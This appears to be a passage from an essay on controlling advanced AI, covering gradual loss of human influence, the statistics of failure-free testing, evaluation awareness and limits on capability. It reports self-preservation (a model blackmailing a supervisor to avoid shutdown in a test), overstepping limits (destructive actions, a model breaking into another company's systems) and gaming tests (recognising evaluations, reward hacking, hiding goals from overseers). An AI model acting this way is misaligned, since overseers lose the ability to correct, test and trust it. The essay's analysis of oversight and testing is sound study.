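The philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that control is always good in itself. As Chin and colleagues summarise his 2022 argument, control over oneself is usually good, but control over others often isn't, and slavery is the extreme case. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have limited but considerable control. The comparison with slavery has force only if machines have interests of their own, which is uncertain. Even if they do, not all control is domination. Bales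 gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Nyholm's argument is a much stronger reason to look for forms of control that a machine with interests could reasonably accept than to give up the power to stop a machine that might kill people.

### Losing influence while every machine obeys

People might also control each machine without controlling their future. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which people no longer shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms of these would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting AI to do so is speculative. His paper concerns machines that seize power, but people might also hand it over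 gradually.

According to Chin and colleagues, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that the economy, culture and states could each drift away from what people want, until people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Incentives would cause this drift, even if no machine disobeyed. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, it would have less reason to care what workers wanted. Each company's machines might stop whenever their owner told them to, but an owner who stopped them would lose business to competitors.

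One reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the government, and could use both to tax automated firms and share the proceeds. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give them time to do this. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring people's loss of influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's, so they don't regard the outcome as inevitable. Drexler's point about strategic decisions is also somewhat reassuring, since no company has to let a machine choose its long-term aims.

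But a company can keep its strategic decisions and still lose influence through thousands of small ones, as Aguirre's client did with the fusion reactor. Votes and property also protect people only if courts and officials enforce them, and those institutions would be using machines too. A gradual loss of influence is easier to reverse in its early stages than a takeover. However, a stop button on each machine doesn't help if any owner who pressed it alone would lose out to competitors. People would need laws or agreements that bind all the competitors at once, and would have to make them while they still had enough influence.

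## What evidence could settle the question

Laws that bind every competitor are costly, and governments are unlikely to pass them while experts disagree about the danger. Nobody can test a superintelligence before somebody builds one, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems and from theory.

### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a machine passes n independent trials without a failure. If its chance of failing each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

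p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three in statistics, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the machine fails less than 1% of the time. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, the standard for catastrophic failures in aircraft, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, but a million copies running at once could do it in about four months.

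Testing many copies helps only if their trials are independent and resemble real use. Identical copies fail in the same situations, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many different situations they encounter. If a million copies all work through the same 10,000 tasks, and a flaw depends only on the task, the test amounts to 10,000 trials. Four months of testing also covers only four months of events, however many copies take part. A fault that appears only on 29 February would be missed by more than nine in ten four-month tests, and would then affect every copy on the same day.

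Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Measuring how fast a program improves as programmers remove its bugs doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

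Systems that act rarely are much easier to test. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing should expose a failure rate at the aviation limit. An emergency stop is used about that rarely, so people could test it far more thoroughly than the machine it stops. The test results would hold only if the machine did not interfere with the stop.

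Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. If she has no other knowledge and has seen t₀ hours of perfect running, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, an evaluator who had no strong prior reason to trust it should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To be confident of a million hours after so short a test, she would need strong reasons from before the test.

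Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the main doubt then shifts to the test itself, including whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Suppose a test indicates one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the test is faulty and the true rate is one in 10,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one in a million hours, a thousand times what the test indicated.

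### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a bridge, an AI system may behave differently when it is being inspected. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic later tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the company's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the company withheld the full results because the model often stated that it was in a test. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

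Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of tests and of real use and asking which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 83%, or 95% when the records showed agents at work. These figures depend on the choice of records. In one of Li's experiments, the choice of model used to produce the records of real use accounted for 11% of the variation in the models' judgments.

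*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evaluation awareness as a key development of the past year. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model said this significantly more often than earlier models.

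It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Other researchers changed a model's internal representation of being in a test, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they mention a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated their task as a test in fewer than 5% of cases, judging by their written reasoning.

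Written reasoning can leave out a lot, however. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models whose internal activity they could inspect. They could use that activity to tell tests from ordinary conversations better than chance in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had noticed a test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise one. Of n clean trials, only n(1 − r) are informative, so the bound on its misbehaviour in unrecognised situations rises from 3/n to

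3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 95% of 10,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences there. The blackmail experiment could therefore overstate the danger, and a clean record could understate it. More realistic tests would reduce both errors, but the trend in Li's results suggests that testers will have to keep improving them as models improve.

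### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate some of the failures that such a small test would miss. The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one if it were sent a thousand times.

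The method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
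4. Extend the line to estimate the worst request in a much larger sample.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of its previous size. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although no request in the original test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

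Jones and colleagues tested forecasts from small samples on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

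This is useful evidence that some rare failures are predictable from common ones. But the experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require extrapolating a millionfold. The method also assumes that the real requests are of the same kind as the test requests. It could estimate how often a certain kind of trick works on a model, but it couldn't predict what a machine would do when it first had a realistic chance of escaping its overseers, because no request in the sample would offer that chance.

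### From work people can check to work they cannot

A test record without failures shows only that nobody noticed one. If graders notice one failure in ten, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 30/n instead of 3/n after n tests with no observed failures, and if they can't recognise failures at all, it gives no bound. Experiments with weak overseers avoid this problem by using questions whose answers the researchers know. These experiments can show that an oversight method works at one level of ability, but people then have to assume that it will work at the next level.

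Littlewood and Strigini consider how far people should trust a new product because the same method has always produced good ones. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Nine well-behaved generations of AI would therefore justify about 91% confidence in the tenth. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably too optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones, and engineers have no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A superintelligence would differ from its predecessors in the ability that matters most here, the ability to defeat its overseers.

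Smaller steps between generations would make the comparison fairer. They would also let people measure how good their checks had been, because a later model could recheck an earlier one's work and find mistakes that people had missed. If the share of missed mistakes rose with each generation, people's checks would be getting less effective. People could confirm many of the newly found mistakes themselves, but they would have to rely on the later model for the rest.

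### What interpretability and theory could add

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could reveal things that behaviour alone doesn't. For example, a machine that deletes the wrong files may have made a mistake or knowingly broken a rule. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This suggests that better knowledge of the rules would not by itself have prevented the actions.

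Interpretability might also help with the problem of models recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. But they had created the difference themselves and knew what to look for. Heidari and colleagues made several models mention tests more often by changing the models' internal activity in one direction, but activity in that direction was a poor guide to which answers would mention a test. A method that can push a model towards a behaviour may therefore be unable to detect it.

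Theory can give people a reason for confidence before testing begins. Suppose a mathematical analysis justifies 90% confidence that a stop mechanism has no faults, and the mechanism then passes 3,000 tests. The chance of failure at the next use is at most about one in 76,000, however often a faulty mechanism would fail. (The worst case is a fault that shows up about once in 3,000 uses, because a more frequent one would probably have appeared in testing and a rarer one is less likely to cause a failure at the next use.) Without the analysis, the same 3,000 tests support a bound of only one in a thousand.

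Formal verification can provide this kind of confidence in simple barriers. Measuring how much would require a record of how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting one. No comparable theory explains which goals a network learns in training or how much weight each one has.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

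Better evidence will end a dispute only if it bears on the claims that divide the two sides. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to look for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

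| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants would block manipulation by other AI systems | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

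Facts about the present were the most common premises but caused relatively few of the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues compare the computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about whether abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to an irreversible disaster.

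The percentages are rough because they come from language models' classifications of what people say on one podcast. But an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues cite also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. Opposing experts in that project talked for months and hardly moved closer to agreement.

Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence will gradually settle disagreements about forecasts, while research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. Progress in 2026 has weakened one such forecast, made by ten of the optimistic speakers, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Waiting for evidence is less helpful for the claim that a catastrophe would be irreversible, since the pessimists want to avoid finding out that way. Causal claims are more promising because researchers can test many of them on existing systems, including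 whether training instils lasting goals and whether one machine can restrain another.

### What each view predicts

The main views make different predictions about what people should see as machines improve:

| View | Observation it predicts | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives machines lasting goals, which they defend | Models resist correction in unrelated tasks, even after clear orders to stop, and interpretability finds the same goal behind each case | Abler models keep accepting correction in tests they don't recognise, and interpretability finds no goal that outlasts a task |
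| Weaker overseers cannot control much abler machines | Oversight fails more often as the gap in ability grows, whatever the task or method | Some methods keep working as the gap grows, even against machines trained to defeat them |
| Reliability will catch up with capability | Failures on tasks of fixed length keep falling, and models get better at flagging their own mistakes | Failures level off above what high-stakes work can tolerate, or confident mistakes remain common |
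| Abler machines fail erratically | Abler models' mistakes on hard tasks vary more between attempts, by measures that don't depend on accuracy | The same mistakes recur, or failures serve a common purpose |
| Machines that design machines will cause an intelligence explosion | Progress keeps accelerating as AI does more of the research | Progress slows even though AI does nearly all of the research |
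| Institutions will keep undependable machines out of dangerous positions | Organisations restrict machines' permissions after incidents and restore them only after better tests | Organisations keep widening permissions despite known failures, or machines do serious harm before release |

Some of this evidence already exists. OpenAI's July incident, in which an unreleased model broke into another company's systems, counts against relying on institutions alone. Graham's reanalysis counts against the idea that more capable machines fail more erratically. Neither is decisive, because one incident doesn't establish a pattern and the reanalysis covered models far weaker than a superintelligence.

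The most dangerous possibility, a machine that hides a wrong goal until it can succeed, is the hardest to rule out. Suppose a safe machine passes a test 99.9% of the time and a deceptive one passes it 99% of the time. If a tester initially thinks the two are equally likely, a pass lowers the probability of deception only from 50% to 49.8%, while a failure raises it to 91%. Many independent tests would eventually distinguish the two machines, but a machine that recognises one kind of test will probably pass every test of that kind. Behavioural tests are therefore much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, so an optimist who wants to persuade a pessimist needs other evidence, such as proofs about barriers or reliable readings of a machine's goals.

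Pessimists need a theory that some observation could contradict. If they take bad behaviour as a sign that a machine is dangerous and good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something, its behaviour isn't evidence for either conclusion. They could avoid this by stating in advance what early deception would look like in a weaker machine that can't yet hide it well, and accepting its absence as evidence against their view.

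### Limits that depend on demonstrated safeguards

In 2026 leading AI companies began to discuss making further progress conditional on evidence. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned.

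On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web (November 2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

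perplexity = e^(average loss)

The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) published its own perplexity figures, and Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by reward). A company at the limit could make its model a much more capable agent without changing how well it predicts text. That would be perverse, because training by reward also leads to reward hacking.

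Kaplan's objection is strong, but any other measure would have problems too. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a temperature scale does. An agreement might work without such a scale, since it needs only a threshold that companies can't cross unnoticed. Companies would find it harder to game several imperfect measures than perplexity alone, if crossing the threshold on any one of them triggered a review.

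Agreeing on what counts as an adequate safeguard would be harder still. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research, and suggests that even competitors might benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds. Companies still often describe their risks in words. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in tests of hacking ability. The change shows that evidence can lead a company to an unwelcome conclusion, but outsiders can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. With a number, they could at least calculate how many failure-free trials would be needed to support it, and check whether anyone had run them.
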